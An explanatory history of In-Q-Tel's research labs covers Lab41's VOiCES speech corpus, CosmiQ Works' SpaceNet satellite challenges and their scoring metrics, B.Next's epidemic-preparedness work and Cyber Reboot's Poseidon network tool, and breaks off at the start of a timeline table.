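# The Origins of IQT Labs: Lab41, CosmiQ Works and B.Next at In-Q-Tel

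## In-Q-Tel and the founding of Lab41

In-Q-Tel, or IQT, is a non-profit investment firm based in Virginia that puts US government money into technology start-ups. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) set it up in 1999 because the agency's technology was falling behind what private companies were building. Investing is still its main business, but from about 2012 it also ran a few small research labs. The first was Lab41, for data analytics, followed by CosmiQ Works (satellite imagery), B.Next (biotechnology and epidemics) and Cyber Reboot (network security). The labs later became a single unit, IQT Labs, which began auditing AI tools in 2021. Lab41 grew out of a complaint within In-Q-Tel that investing alone could do little.

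### How In-Q-Tel invests

In-Q-Tel is legally separate from the CIA and the rest of the government. According to IQT's *our history*, it works for more than a dozen US government bodies, including the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Space Force, and for the British and Australian intelligence services. In *Meet the CIA-backed venture fund behind Palantir, Anduril*, Erik German (2025) reported that it had nearly 200 staff and roughly $1 billion in assets. In-Q-Tel receives around $100 million of public money a year to invest, looks into about 1,000 companies a year, and has helped launch more than 800 since it began.

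Reinert (2013), in the law journal comment *In-Q-Tel*, described how a CIA office called the In-Q-Tel Interface Center gives the firm unclassified descriptions of problems. In-Q-Tel's staff then look for start-ups already building something close to a solution, and the firm usually puts between $500,000 and $3 million into one it chooses. Only 15 to 20% of that buys shares. The rest, at least $1.6 million of a $2 million deal, pays for licences and for adapting the product to the CIA's needs. For example, if a company makes a good antenna but the CIA needs one half the size, In-Q-Tel can pay the company to make it smaller. In-Q-Tel also makes smaller investments, typically $250,000 to $500,000, that buy only shares and give it an early view of a new technology.

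The company is meant to keep selling to ordinary customers, whose money pays for most later improvements. The best-known case is Keyhole, a mapping company In-Q-Tel backed in 2003. Within weeks, the Pentagon was using its software to support troops in Iraq. Google later bought the company and turned the product into Google Earth.

Profit is secondary for In-Q-Tel. Its chief executive, Steve Bowsher, told German that the goal is "pilots and adoptions", meaning that people in government first try a product and then keep it. The firm's programme for a 2016 meeting of company heads, published by The Intercept as *In-Q-Tel CEO Summit* (2016), lists 70% of the technologies as reaching a pilot but gives no figure for adoptions.

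Reinert thought the whole arrangement was a mistake, arguing that the CIA was badly placed to succeed at venture capital and that government stakes in private companies raise ethical problems. Lab41 grew out of a narrower complaint by someone who thought the investing worked.

### Why investing was not enough

Bob Gleichauf joined In-Q-Tel from the network-equipment maker Cisco in about 2009 and later led the effort to build Lab41. Gleichauf (2013) explained why in *Bob Gleichauf, Lab41, In-Q-Tel (DG'13)*, a talk at the New York data conference Data Gotham. He said that In-Q-Tel had a working pipeline for finding technology and handing it to the government, but could then only hope that the government would use it well.

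In his view, that hope often failed with "big data" products for two reasons. First, these products spread data and computation across many machines, while the agencies had older systems, built as self-contained stacks, that were not going away. Making a new product work with all of them required engineering a whole system, which a start-up selling one component could not do. Second, some products became what he called "shelfware". They were bought and delivered but never deployed, because the buyer had not consulted the people who would have had to install and run them.

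Gleichauf gave no count of these unused purchases, and he was speaking to recruit people for his lab, so his account is best treated as testimony from a well-placed insider. In response to the problem he described, he and his colleagues wrote a short paper arguing that agencies would get the full return on their purchases only if they could also integrate them, and that this called for a new kind of employee, the data scientist. Lab41 was to be a "playground" where data scientists could try things out and see what broke.

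### The challenge lab

Gleichauf called Lab41 a "challenge lab". A project began when an agency brought in a problem and the staff picked one part of it. If the agency wanted to analyse social networks, the lab might take on only the graph database, the software that stores people as points and their relationships as links. From there, the work could move to whatever proved important. Working on small parts also helped the lab avoid duplicating what start-ups, universities and government-funded research centres such as MITRE were already doing.

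The lab then recruited people from government, industry and universities, with In-Q-Tel representing the venture capital world. It paid none of them, and Gleichauf described the method as "begging and borrowing". Some came to the lab's rooms in Menlo Park, California, for three weeks or a month, others for a series of three-week stints over half a year. Gleichauf would have preferred a mostly virtual lab, but some of the decision-makers wanted a building. The lab supplied unclassified data and clusters of shared computers. Companies could keep their proprietary work private, but whatever the group made together went onto the code-sharing site GitHub as open source, for anyone to use and change. This settled the question of ownership in advance, which often causes disputes in this kind of collaboration.

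Gleichauf seems to have cared as much about what government staff took home from their visits as about the code. They would return knowing whom to phone and having seen how people worked in Silicon Valley. When a colleague of fifteen years insisted that something could not be done that way, they could answer that a company in California was doing it. Gleichauf hoped for a slow "insurrectional movement" of analysts. It is hard to know whether one ever formed, because phone calls between former colleagues, unlike code, leave no public record.

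Gleichauf's best example of the method is an abandoned project on extracting data from many sources, converting it to a usable form and loading it into the system where analysts work. The lab planned to spend six months on it but stopped after four weeks. By then the team had found one part of the problem that no published research or product addressed, and three start-ups, still operating in secret, that were already working on a large part of the rest. The lab introduced the agency to the start-ups and left the matter to In-Q-Tel's investors. Gleichauf's advice about such projects was "Don't sustain it" merely because you have already assembled a team.

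This example fits slightly awkwardly with the argument that investing was not enough, because the solution was more investing. But although In-Q-Tel was already meeting 800 to 900 companies a year, by Gleichauf's account it found these three through the lab's work on the problem. Lab41 could help find companies to invest in even when it produced very little code.

The lab's founding date is uncertain. IQT's company timeline gives 2012 as the launch date. In a talk posted online in October 2013, Gleichauf pointed his audience to work from "our first six months of existence", which suggests the lab started that spring. A 2016 In-Q-Tel article reportedly describes the labs as running since 2013. Both dates may be right if In-Q-Tel approved and announced the lab in 2012 and the first projects began some months later, but that is a guess. Gleichauf was also imprecise about dates. In the same talk,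 he said In-Q-Tel was founded thirteen years earlier, which is off by about a year. The official date of 2012 is safer for the launch, and 2013 is safer for the first published work.

### Working without the agencies' data

Because Lab41 kept everything unclassified, it could not practise on the data its sponsors cared about. Hermes, a project that began in late 2015, shows how the staff worked around this. Lab41 wanted to know whether recommender systems, which predict from past behaviour which film or product a person will want next, could also help people in large organisations find useful data, code and experts.

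The team collected public datasets as substitutes for organisations' own records, which it would ideally have used. The Lab41 data scientist Alexander Gude explained in KDnuggets' *9 Must-Have Datasets for Investigating Recommender Systems* (2016) that there were far too many organisations to approach, and that most would hesitate to show their data to outsiders. The public datasets included film ratings, joke ratings, the edit history of Wikipedia and a set of Python programs. They differ widely in density, the share of all possible pairs of user and item that have a rating. Density is 31.5% for the jokes, about 4% for the smallest set of film ratings and 0.0015% for Wikipedia. An organisation could look for the public dataset most like its own and start with whichever algorithm had done well on it. This works only to the extent that the two datasets are alike, and Gude could only say he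 believed that the more unusual datasets would be closest to real ones.

Lab41's GitHub account holds 69 code repositories. One of them, *Hermes*, has been read-only since December 2017. Another, PySEAL, made a Microsoft encryption library usable from Python; the library lets a computer calculate with data while the data stays encrypted. A third, sunny-side-up, was a project on sentiment analysis, which means judging from a text whether its writer feels positive or negative.

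### VOiCES

For a speech project, Lab41 went further and made the missing data itself. Speech software learns from labelled data, in this case recordings with a transcript and the speaker's identity attached. Developers train a program on some of the recordings and test it on others, since it could score well on its training data by memorising it. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether a certain person is speaking, the program can give a false positive, reporting the person when someone else is talking, or a false negative, missing the person when they are speaking.

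Most public speech data consisted of single voices recorded close to the microphone. To imitate a noisy room, researchers usually used software to add noise and simulate echo, but programs trained on these altered recordings performed worse in real rooms. Lab41 wanted recordings made in real rooms, so it turned to SRI International, a research institute with long experience of collecting audio. Government partners had recommended SRI, according to the institute's *VOiCES*.

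*Voices Obscured in Complex Environmental Settings (VOICES) corpus* (Richey, Barrios and colleagues, 2018) describes how the two teams re-recorded clean speech in furnished rooms. They took 15 hours of speech, in 3,903 files, from LibriSpeech, a public collection of audiobook readings. The recordings came from 300 readers, half of them women. The teams played the files through a loudspeaker in two rooms, one about 12 feet by 9 and the other about 19 by 13, and recorded them with twelve microphones. Some microphones stood on the table in front of the loudspeaker, some across the room, and a few behind obstructions. A motorised platform turned the loudspeaker ten degrees every hour, because people move their heads when they talk.

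Each room had four sessions: one with no added noise, one with a television playing, one with music and one with "babble", nine overlapping voices taken from recordings of US government meetings. Twelve microphones recorded 3,903 files in each of the eight sessions, producing 374,688 recordings, or 1,440 hours of audio. The original readings came with transcripts and names, so the new recordings were already labelled and nobody had to transcribe them.

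The teams then ran SRI's existing speech recogniser on part of the collection to see how much harder it was. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words the program gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says the ten words "call Bill before the meeting starts at noon tomorrow morning" and the program writes "call Phil before meeting starts at noon and tomorrow morning", one word is wrong (Phil), one is missing (the) and one is extra (and). Three errors in ten words give a word error rate of 30%.

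SRI's recogniser did about that badly when music was playing. The error rates below are for the smaller room. The middle column gives the average strength of the speech relative to the background, in decibels.

| Recording | Speech relative to background (dB) | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original clean speech | 41.7 | 9.3% |
| Replayed, no added noise | 23.6 | 19.0% |
| Replayed with television | 22.2 | 27.6% |
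| Replayed with music | 19.2 | 29.3% |
| Replayed with babble | 18.4 | 33.0% |

Before any noise was added, distance and the room's acoustics roughly doubled the error rate, from 9.3% to 19.0%. The recogniser had already trained on speech with artificial echo, so this is fair evidence that simulation was not preparing programs for real rooms. The test could not show how much training on real recordings would help, because nobody had yet tried it with this recogniser. VOiCES also differed from real conversation, since people talk louder when a television is on, while its audiobooks were played at a fixed volume.

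Speaker recognition accuracy fell similarly. A speaker recognition program scores each recording, and its developers choose how high the score must be to count as a match. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives but more false negatives. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the false positive and false negative rates are equal. For SRI's system, it rose from 5.7% on the clean speech to about 11% at the nearest microphones and 15 to 17% at the far ones, again without added noise.

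Lab41 and SRI published the collection under a licence that allows free use, including commercial use. According to IQT Labs' *Dataset Specifics and Reading Material*, the first release covered 200 speakers, with the other 100 held back so that later tests would use voices nobody had trained on. A public competition followed in early 2019. *The VOiCES from a Distance Challenge 2019 Evaluation Plan* (Nandwana, Van Hout and colleagues, 2019) set two tasks. In one, entrants transcribed distant speech, and the organisers ranked them by word error rate. In the other, a program compared a sample of a known speaker with a second recording and judged whether the same person was talking in both.

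For speaker recognition the organisers did not use the equal error rate. They assumed that the person in question would be present in only one recording in a hundred, and treated one false positive as just as costly as one false negative. The score then works out as

false-negative rate + 99 × false-positive rate,

where lower is better and a program that always answers "no" scores 1. A program that misses the right speaker 10% of the time and wrongly reports one 0.1% of the time scores 0.10 + 0.099, or about 0.2. The tiny false-positive rate costs almost as much as the large false-negative rate, as it should when nearly every recording is of someone else.

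Entrants had the test recordings for a week, and the rules forbade them to listen to any. By SRI's count, sixty organisations registered, and the competition led to about a dozen papers that September at Interspeech, the main speech-research conference. Recordings from more rooms brought the collection to more than 3,800 hours. In October 2019, IQT Labs' *News, Events, and Meetings* (2019) reported that Lab41 and SRI had begun a pilot for a second collection. Lab41 was still using its own name then, and In-Q-Tel later folded it into IQT Labs.

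## CosmiQ Works and open satellite data

In-Q-Tel's second lab, CosmiQ Works, also ended up making data it could not find, namely satellite images with buildings and roads marked. Ryan Lewis co-founded it in 2015 after two years on In-Q-Tel's investment team, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Ryan Lewis*. New companies were launching satellites more cheaply than before, and the lab's job was to help US intelligence agencies use what those companies sold. It was a challenge lab like Lab41, and it also helped In-Q-Tel's investors deal with space start-ups.

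### The shortage of labelled images

Lewis explained the lab's thinking in an early 2020 podcast, Kratos' *Space Start-Ups, Geospatial Analytics using AI and New Space Technology*. He was following the example of ImageNet, a public collection of 14 million labelled photographs used in much of the early research on computer vision. Lewis thought software trained on such photographs could help with satellite images only up to a point, because deciding whether a photograph shows people is a different problem from tracing every building in a city seen from above.

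Little free data existed for the second task. *SpaceNet* (Van Etten, Lindenbaum and Bacastow, 2018) describes the alternatives. One dataset had precise labels but covered only 4.8 square kilometres of two German cities. Another covered 2,600 square kilometres of Massachusetts, but each pixel spanned a metre of ground, and the labels came unchecked from OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-drawn map.

CosmiQ Works began SpaceNet as an informal collaboration with the satellite company DigitalGlobe, to see whether anyone wanted such data. By the time SpaceNet launched in August 2016, the chip-maker NVIDIA and Amazon Web Services had joined, with Amazon hosting the files for free download. In its launch announcement, DigitalGlobe (2016) said the partners expected to release more than 60 million labelled images over time.

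The DigitalGlobe, Radiant Solutions and Maxar named in accounts of SpaceNet are all parts of what became one company. The space company MDA bought DigitalGlobe in October 2017 and renamed the combined business Maxar Technologies. It also merged DigitalGlobe's services arm with one of its own units to form Radiant Solutions (MDA 2017). NVIDIA was a separate company, and by early 2020 Lewis's podcast host no longer listed it among the partners.

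### Rio de Janeiro and the scoring of buildings

In the first challenge, in 2016, entrants had to find the buildings in Rio de Janeiro. DigitalGlobe supplied images covering 2,544 square kilometres at 50 centimetres per pixel. In its announcement, the company called the images a contribution and mentioned no purchase, so CosmiQ may not have paid for them. DigitalGlobe's mapping staff produced 382,534 building outlines, drafting them partly with software and then correcting them by hand. They gave each street address its own outline even where houses touched, and estimated the shape of any roof they could only partly see.

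The partners cut the images into tiles 200 metres square. They released 60% of the data for training, used 20% for testing and held back 20% for validation. Entrants competed for prize money on Topcoder, a website that runs programming contests, and SpaceNet published the winners' code as open source.

The organisers used intersection over union (IoU) to decide whether a program had found a building. IoU is the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the total area they cover. An IoU of at least 0.5 counted as a match. Suppose a building is a square with 10-metre sides, and a program draws a square of the right size 2 metres too far east. The squares share 80 square metres and together cover 120, so the IoU is 0.67 and the program has found the building. If the program is 4 metres off, the IoU is 60/140, or 0.43, and the program gets a false positive for the misplaced outline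 and a false negative for the missed building.

The F1 score sums up performance over a whole city. It combines precision, the share of the program's outlines that match a building, with recall, the share of buildings that the program found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a program draws eight outlines in an area with ten buildings and six of them match, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 score is 0.67.

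The winner in Rio scored only 0.26, and every program had trouble separating the row houses in the crowded centre. The second challenge covered parts of Las Vegas, Paris, Shanghai and Khartoum at 30 centimetres per pixel. Its winner averaged 0.69, with 0.89 in Las Vegas, where many houses stand well apart, and 0.54 in Khartoum, where buildings blend into the ground.

Lewis told Kratos that the sharper images alone had made a substantial difference. Van Etten and colleagues pointed out that the labels had also improved and the new cities were less dense, and they thought better entries might have helped too. Better entries probably account for little of the gain, because CosmiQ's own detection program, YOLT, improved from 0.21 to 0.60 between the two challenges, nearly as much as the winning score did. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the data, though the scores don't show how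 much was due to sharper images rather than better labels or less dense cities.

### Scoring roads by the routes they allow

The third challenge used the same four cities, with about 8,700 kilometres of road marked along the centre line. CosmiQ wanted maps for planning journeys, and the usual method of counting correctly labelled pixels was a poor test of that. Van Etten and colleagues compared two predictions of the same streets. One connected every road but got the widths wrong, and its pixel-based F1 score was 0.82. The other got the widths right but left a gap in a road, as often happens under overhanging trees, and it scored 0.95 even though a driver could not rely on it.

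CosmiQ therefore devised a measure called average path length similarity (APLS). It compares the shortest route between two points on the true map with the shortest route between the same points on the predicted map, and repeats this for every pair of points:

C = 1 − (1/N) × Σ min(1, |L − L′| / L).

Here L is the length of a route on the true map, L′ is its length on the predicted map and N is the number of routes. The points are junctions, road ends and extra points every 50 metres. A route missing from the predicted map gets the maximum penalty of 1.

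In an example with three routes, the program reproduces the first exactly, for a penalty of 0. It misses some streets along the second, so a 948-metre trip becomes a 1,027-metre detour and the penalty is 79/948, or 0.08. It misses the third route entirely, for a penalty of 1. The average penalty is 0.36, so C is 1 − 0.36, or 0.64. A break in a main road raises the average penalty far more than a missing cul-de-sac does, because more routes use the main road.

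This calculation does not penalise a program for adding roads that don't exist, since it only checks real routes. The organisers therefore ran it again in the other direction, starting from points on the predicted map. The final APLS is the harmonic mean of the two results, 2 × C₁ × C₂ / (C₁ + C₂), which is closer to the lower one. A program with 0.9 in one direction and 0.3 in the other gets 0.45, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.6.

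| Challenge | Measure | CosmiQ's best baseline | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Buildings, Rio de Janeiro | F1 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 2. Buildings, four cities | F1 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| 3. Roads, four cities | APLS | 0.49 | 0.67 |

The top three road entries took much the same approach and scored within 0.001 of each other. Their programs marked the pixels likely to be road, thinned them to lines and joined the lines into a network. Van Etten and colleagues wrote that the results could be used directly for routing. That seems optimistic, because the winner scored 0.67, losing about a third of the available credit to missing or wrong-length routes. In one part of Khartoum, the winning program handled the paved roads well but missed several dirt roads.

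### Tracking buildings over time

Later challenges covered radar, road travel times, and images taken at a slant. In SpaceNet 7, held in autumn 2020, entrants had to track individual buildings over about two years. The satellite company Planet provided monthly images of 101 places on six continents. Each pixel spanned about 4 metres, so the median building covered only 12 pixels.

*The Multi-Temporal Urban Development SpaceNet Dataset* (Van Etten, Hogan and colleagues, 2021) describes how five people spent seven months labeling the dataset. They outlined and numbered the buildings in the first image, then copied the outlines to the next month's image and edited them only where they were confident that a building had appeared or disappeared. When a shape was unclear, they checked it against a sharper map, so the labels contain detail that a person could not see in the monthly images.

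The organisers lowered the IoU needed for a match to 0.25 because the buildings were small. They also introduced a measure called SpaceNet Change and Object Tracking (SCOT), which combines two versions of the F1 score. The tracking score counts a match only if the program keeps the same number for the building. If it labels a house 12 in March and 47 in April, the April match does not count. The change score covers only buildings that appear for the first time.

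The winners were four engineers from the Chinese company Baidu. They assumed that buildings don't change once built, so their program combined the images from all the months to draw each outline once, then worked out when the building had appeared. *The SpaceNet Multi-Temporal Urban Development Challenge* (Van Etten and Hogan, 2021) reports that the program scored 41.00 out of 100, against 17.11 for CosmiQ's baseline. On a scale from 0 to 1, it averaged 0.61 for tracking buildings but only 0.20 for detecting new ones, which is a serious weakness in a tool meant to help estimate population growth.

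Van Etten and Hogan also found that the winning program did better where the pixels were larger, even though larger pixels show less detail. This was because Planet's processing made each pixel cover less ground farther from the equator, where the program did worse. Distance from the equator and the SCOT score had a strong correlation of −0.70. In two of the places, the change score was 0.30 at 20 degrees of latitude and 0.09 at 40 degrees. Van Etten and Hogan suspected that longer shadows and greater seasonal change lowered the scores at higher latitudes, but they did not test this. Other differences between latitudes, such as how people build, could also explain the pattern.

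### The handover and the claim of value to government

CosmiQ Works handed leadership of SpaceNet to Maxar in March 2021, when In-Q-Tel folded the lab into IQT Labs. Van Etten's farewell post, *SpaceNet Leaves its Current Orbit*, listed seven challenges, about 67,000 square kilometres of imagery, more than 11 million labelled building outlines and about 20,000 kilometres of roads.

These totals count many buildings and areas more than once. SpaceNet 7 alone has 11,079,262 building labels, but they are monthly labels for 538,073 buildings. It also accounts for 41,250 square kilometres of the imagery, which consists of monthly images of less than 2,000 square kilometres of ground. Even with the repeats, 67,000 square kilometres would make only about 1.7 million tiles of the size used in Rio, far fewer than the 60 million images the partners had hoped for.

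Van Etten also wrote that SpaceNet had shown the value of open challenges to the US government. As an example, he said its work on roads and routing applied immediately to "numerous national security missions". He did not name any of these missions, or any agency that had used a winning program.

The best public evidence of government interest concerns the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images for the military and intelligence agencies. In September 2016, the NGA announced that it would take part in SpaceNet and expected this to speed up the automation of its own work, according to CHIPS's *NGA capitalizes on SpaceNet's efforts* (2016). It was an official partner by the seventh challenge. Its participation shows that it thought SpaceNet worth its time, but is not evidence of the "pilots and adoptions" by which In-Q-Tel judges its investments.

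Secrecy could explain the gap, since an agency could download the code and never mention it. The benefit may also have been indirect, because Maxar, a major supplier of images and analysis to the NGA, could have used what it learned from SpaceNet in its own products. Both explanations are guesses, but the evidence that SpaceNet was valuable to researchers is much stronger. By the time CosmiQ left, more than 100 academic papers had cited the dataset, and Maxar counted 36 open-source algorithms and participants from more than 80 countries.

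### SpaceNet after CosmiQ

Maxar planned an eighth challenge for late 2021, and it ran in 2022. Entrants had to find buildings and roads in images taken before a flood and use later images to decide which ones the water had reached. The training data came from Germany and Louisiana, and the final test used a third location that the organisers kept secret. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, built the baseline program.

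Hänsch, Arndt and colleagues (2022) reported in *SpaceNet 8* that this baseline scored an APLS of only 0.12 in the third location. When they trained it on half of that location and tested it on the other half, it scored 0.45. The lower score is more realistic because rescuers would usually need the program in places it wasn't trained on.

SpaceNet 9 opened in April 2025. Radar satellites can capture images through cloud and at night, which makes them useful after a disaster, but radar distorts tall objects and is hard to line up with an ordinary image of the same area. The organisers asked entrants to calculate how far each pixel had to move to align the two. The images started out about 34 metres apart. The five best programs cut this to under 13 metres, and the best result on the private test data was 6.7 metres, according to *SpaceNet 9* (2026). In October 2025, Maxar's imagery business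 changed its name again, to Vantor, according to Breaking Defense's *What's in a name* (2025). It remains a SpaceNet partner under that name.

Researchers still use the data from CosmiQ's early challenges to test new methods. *ConInfer* (2026) used the images of the four cities to test how well a program could pick out roads without any training for the task. *Close the Loop on the Retrievability Gap* (November 2026) used them to compare methods of pansharpening, which merges a satellite's sharp black-and-white image with its blurrier colour one. A merged image can look good but have lost detail that mapping software needs, so the researchers ran the same building-finding and road-finding programs on each method's output and scored the results with F1 and APLS.

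## B.Next, Cyber Reboot and the merger into IQT Labs

Lab41 and CosmiQ Works published data and code that outsiders can still test. In-Q-Tel's other two labs left less of a public record. B.Next, which worked on biotechnology and epidemics, mostly produced advice. Cyber Reboot, which worked on network security, is easiest to follow through one program, Poseidon.

### Why In-Q-Tel wanted a biology lab

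Tara O'Toole, a physician, led B.Next from 2014, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tara O’Toole, M.D*. She had directed two university centres on biological threats and then run science and technology at the Department of Homeland Security. In-Q-Tel first called the lab BiologyNext, the name O'Toole and her deputy, Stephanie Rogers, used when they explained its purpose in *Mission Possible* (2016), from In-Q-Tel's magazine, IQT Quarterly.

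They expected large epidemics to become more frequent and spread faster. A warmer climate moves disease-carrying animals into temperate countries. Hundreds of millions of people live in crowded cities with poor sanitation, and others are moving into remote areas where they meet unfamiliar microbes. Industrial farms keep huge numbers of animals close to each other and to people. Once a disease takes hold, air travel can carry it across the world within a day.

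Some evidence for this came from another article in the same issue, by Peter Daszak of the EcoHealth Alliance, a research organisation. Daszak and his colleagues had listed the new infectious diseases that had appeared in people since 1960. They found that such diseases had become more common and that about 60% came from animals. Better reporting could have produced the same trend, so they adjusted for the number of articles published each year in one medical journal. The correction was crude, and the numbers peaked in the 1980s, which Daszak linked to HIV. The number of new diseases is also a poor measure of how many people they kill. Infections accounted for all ten leading causes of death in the United States in 1850, but for only one, influenza and pneumonia, in 2010, according to the issue's introduction.

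The case for the lab therefore rested on rare disasters more than on a rising everyday toll. O'Toole and Rogers's main example was the Ebola outbreak that began in West Africa in 2013. By November 2015 it had infected more than 28,000 people and killed more than 11,000. Perhaps as many more had died of malaria that went untreated during the epidemic. The US government had spent over $2.3 billion on the response, and the health systems of three countries had nearly collapsed.

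O'Toole and Rogers also feared deliberate epidemics. The techniques for making new medicines can help someone make a weapon, and they get cheaper and easier to use as they mature. A weapons project is hard to detect because it needs the same knowledge and materials as legitimate research. O'Toole made this case more forcefully to a Senate subcommittee in November 2019, weeks before the first reports of COVID-19. She testified that the United States had itself built biological weapons until 1969, and that its tests showed they could kill over areas as large as nuclear weapons could (O'Toole, 2019, *Testimony of Tara O'Toole, MD, MPH*). The tests are good evidence of what a rich state could do even with 1960s technology, but much weaker evidence about small groups, which would have neither the staff nor the test sites.

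O'Toole and Rogers argued that the same advances could also favour defence. The traditional approach of stockpiling drugs and vaccines against known threats is of little use against a new microbe. If scientists could quickly identify any new microbe and design a vaccine for it, people would be protected against both natural and engineered diseases. But an attacker needs only one microbe to work, while defenders have to detect it, make and test a vaccine, and deliver it to millions of people. Much of that work falls to governments and manufacturers, and O'Toole and Rogers accepted that success would take political will and money as well as technology.

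### The technology architecture

B.Next's main product was to be a "technology architecture", a map of everything needed to stop an epidemic and the technologies that could do each part. If patients in several towns fall ill with a disease their doctors don't recognise, someone first has to notice that the cases are connected. Diagnostic tests then have to detect a previously unrecorded microbe, which O'Toole and Rogers called "Agent X". Once scientists have read its genetic code, they can design a vaccine, which factories then have to make in large quantities. Throughout, officials need current information about where the disease is and which measures are working.

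The lab did not intend to build all of this. The map would help In-Q-Tel decide what to invest in by showing which parts existed and which were missing. Lab41's abandoned data project had similarly led the firm to three start-ups.

To fill gaps in its knowledge, B.Next began holding roundtables with experts from companies, universities and government. It planned to publish summaries and hoped the participants would keep talking to each other afterwards.

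O'Toole and Rogers also proposed two "challenge" projects, like Lab41's, to show that parts of the map could work. One addressed disease surveillance, where information about an outbreak usually lagged events by days or weeks despite decades of work and billions of dollars. It was a test bed that would let researchers compare surveillance systems for effectiveness, cost and practicality. For example, they could give several systems the data from a past outbreak and see which detected it first and how many false positives each produced.

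The other project would have used machine learning to find vaccine targets. The immune system recognises a microbe by small parts of it, called epitopes, and a vaccine has to present the right ones. A program trained on epitopes from known microbes might predict which parts of a new microbe to use in a vaccine, saving time in the laboratory. This project would have filled less of a gap than the test bed, since the same issue of the magazine carried an article by EpiVax researchers about computer tools for designing vaccines from a microbe's genetic code.

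B.Next carried out the first half of its plan. In an undated message announcing the lab's website, Rogers offered readers the architecture, along with roundtable discussions, articles and scientific studies. By then the lab had taken the name B.Next. It is unclear whether either demonstration project went ahead. When O'Toole testified in 2019, she still called for better information during outbreaks and faster vaccine design, presenting both as things the country needed to develop or deploy.

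### B.Next during COVID-19

B.Next had been set up to prepare for emergencies like COVID-19, and much of its public response to the pandemic was explanatory. In May 2020, In-Q-Tel released podcast episodes in which the lab's staff discussed vaccines, testing, and wearable sensors that could let hospitals monitor patients at home. They recorded the vaccine episode on 15 May, just before the government announced Operation Warp Speed, its programme to speed up vaccine development. In-Q-Tel also compiled a database of available COVID-19 tests.

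The labs also did some technical work on COVID-19, though not all of it was B.Next's. IQT lists three projects under the shared name IQT Labs. COVIZ explored ways to show the uncertainty in forecasts, Infodemic matched claims about the disease with existing fact-checks, and Retidi used the labs' algorithms to investigate where the virus came from and which animal had carried it. The list gives a one-line aim for each project but no results.

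B.Next's most substantial public effort was a podcast series on outbreak forecasting, which began in July 2020. Dylan George, a vice-president at the lab, presented most of it with Caitlin Rivers of Johns Hopkins University. Their guests included Jeff Shaman, who forecasts infectious diseases at Columbia University, and Nick Reich, who worked with public health agencies on forecasts. Reich talked about the need for more and better data and a hub for COVID-19 forecasts at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

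At least four other episodes featured companies that In-Q-Tel had invested in. Two were interviews with people from Metabiota, which estimated the risk of epidemics. In the others, the head of OmniSci described using its software to study people's movements and the spread of the virus, and the head of Outlier.AI discussed a daily report on unexpected changes in pandemic data. IQT disclosed the investments in its episode descriptions, but the interviews are still better evidence of what the companies offered than of how well their products worked.

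In one episode, George and Rivers called for a national centre for disease forecasting. They compared it to weather forecasting, which can warn people before a storm reaches them. The comparison is imperfect because a forecast can change the course of an outbreak but not of a storm. If people stay at home after hearing that an outbreak is coming, a forecast that would have been correct may turn out wrong.

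The CDC did set up such a centre, and George became its director, according to the CDC's *Dylan George, Ph.D*. Almost two years after its launch, the centre had modelled the Omicron variant of COVID-19 and an outbreak of mpox, and its users included the White House. It was also about to start a five-year, $262 million network for outbreak modelling, according to *Dr. Dylan George, Director, CDC Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics (CFA)*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. George's appointment is the clearest case of someone from the labs going on to build, inside government, what a lab had publicly argued for, although he had worked elsewhere in between and his appointment doesn't prove that the podcast contributed to the centre's creation.

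### Cyber Reboot and Poseidon

Short accounts of the merger tend to leave out Cyber Reboot, the fourth lab. Its director in the year to March 2017 was T. Shea, according to the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *In Q Tel Inc*. By the following year Shea had moved to running In-Q-Tel's technology programmes. One of the lab's early tools, Vent, automated the collection and analysis of network traffic, and this was also the basis of Poseidon, which Cyber Reboot started jointly with Lab41.

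Poseidon tries to work out what each device on a network is and what it is doing. IQT Labs' *Software Defined Network Situational Awareness* explains that it works best on a software-defined network, where a central program called a controller tells the switches how to direct traffic. Poseidon uses a controller called Faucet and works in four steps:

1. **Capture.** Faucet reports that a device has appeared, along with its address and the port it is using. Poseidon has the switch send a copy of the device's traffic to a computer that records it. The recording leaves out most of the content and keeps the headers, which show where each packet of data came from and where it was going.
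2. **Extract features.** Poseidon turns the headers into measurements that a machine-learning program can use.
3. **Classify.** A program trained on labelled data compares the measurements with those of known devices and predicts what the new one is. A printer, for instance, might mostly receive files from computers in the same building, while a laptop contacts many addresses outside it.
4. **Report.** Poseidon shows the result to the people running the network and gives them ways to act on it.

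The project originally aimed to detect abnormal behaviour, and knowing what a device is would help with that. If a device that looked like a printer yesterday starts contacting every other machine in the building, someone may have broken into it. But the team found too little modern, public, labelled data from real networks to train programs to detect such behaviour. It kept this as a long-term aim and concentrated on identifying devices. It also made Poseidon a framework in which other people could run their own programs.

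Lab41 and CosmiQ Works had faced the same shortage of data for speech and satellite images, and had responded by making large public datasets. IQT Labs said it was working on better network data, but gave no figures for that work or for how accurately Poseidon identified devices. Network data may be harder to publish because even the headers from an organisation's network show who was communicating with whom, whereas a recording of an audiobook reveals nothing private. Poseidon creates a similar risk because it stores information about the network and can change the network's settings. IQT Labs warned users to secure the computer that runs it.

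In-Q-Tel later extended the idea to biology. Bright Poseidon, which IQT lists as a project with B.Next, was meant to identify the laboratory instruments on a network and what they were doing. Together, the two Poseidon projects involved three of the four labs before In-Q-Tel merged them. CosmiQ Works also had links to the other labs. Its co-founder, Ryan Lewis, joined George for one of the Metabiota interviews, and a podcast episode in June 2020 compared what the labs had learned about training data from projects on satellite images, biotechnology and artificial data.

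### From a collective name to a single unit

"IQT Labs" began as a name for several separate labs. O'Toole and Rogers wrote in IQT Quarterly that In-Q-Tel had launched "four strategic initiatives, known collectively as IQT Labs" since 2013. They didn't list the four, but almost certainly meant Lab41, CosmiQ Works, Cyber Reboot and their own lab, B.Next.

The group soon had its own director, Lisa Porter. According to the biography *Lisa Porter*, she had been the first head of IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. The table lists her appointment and those of her successors with the other dated evidence about the merger. The executives' titles come from ProPublica, whose records give only their initials.

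| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2016 | "IQT Labs" is the collective name of four initiatives |
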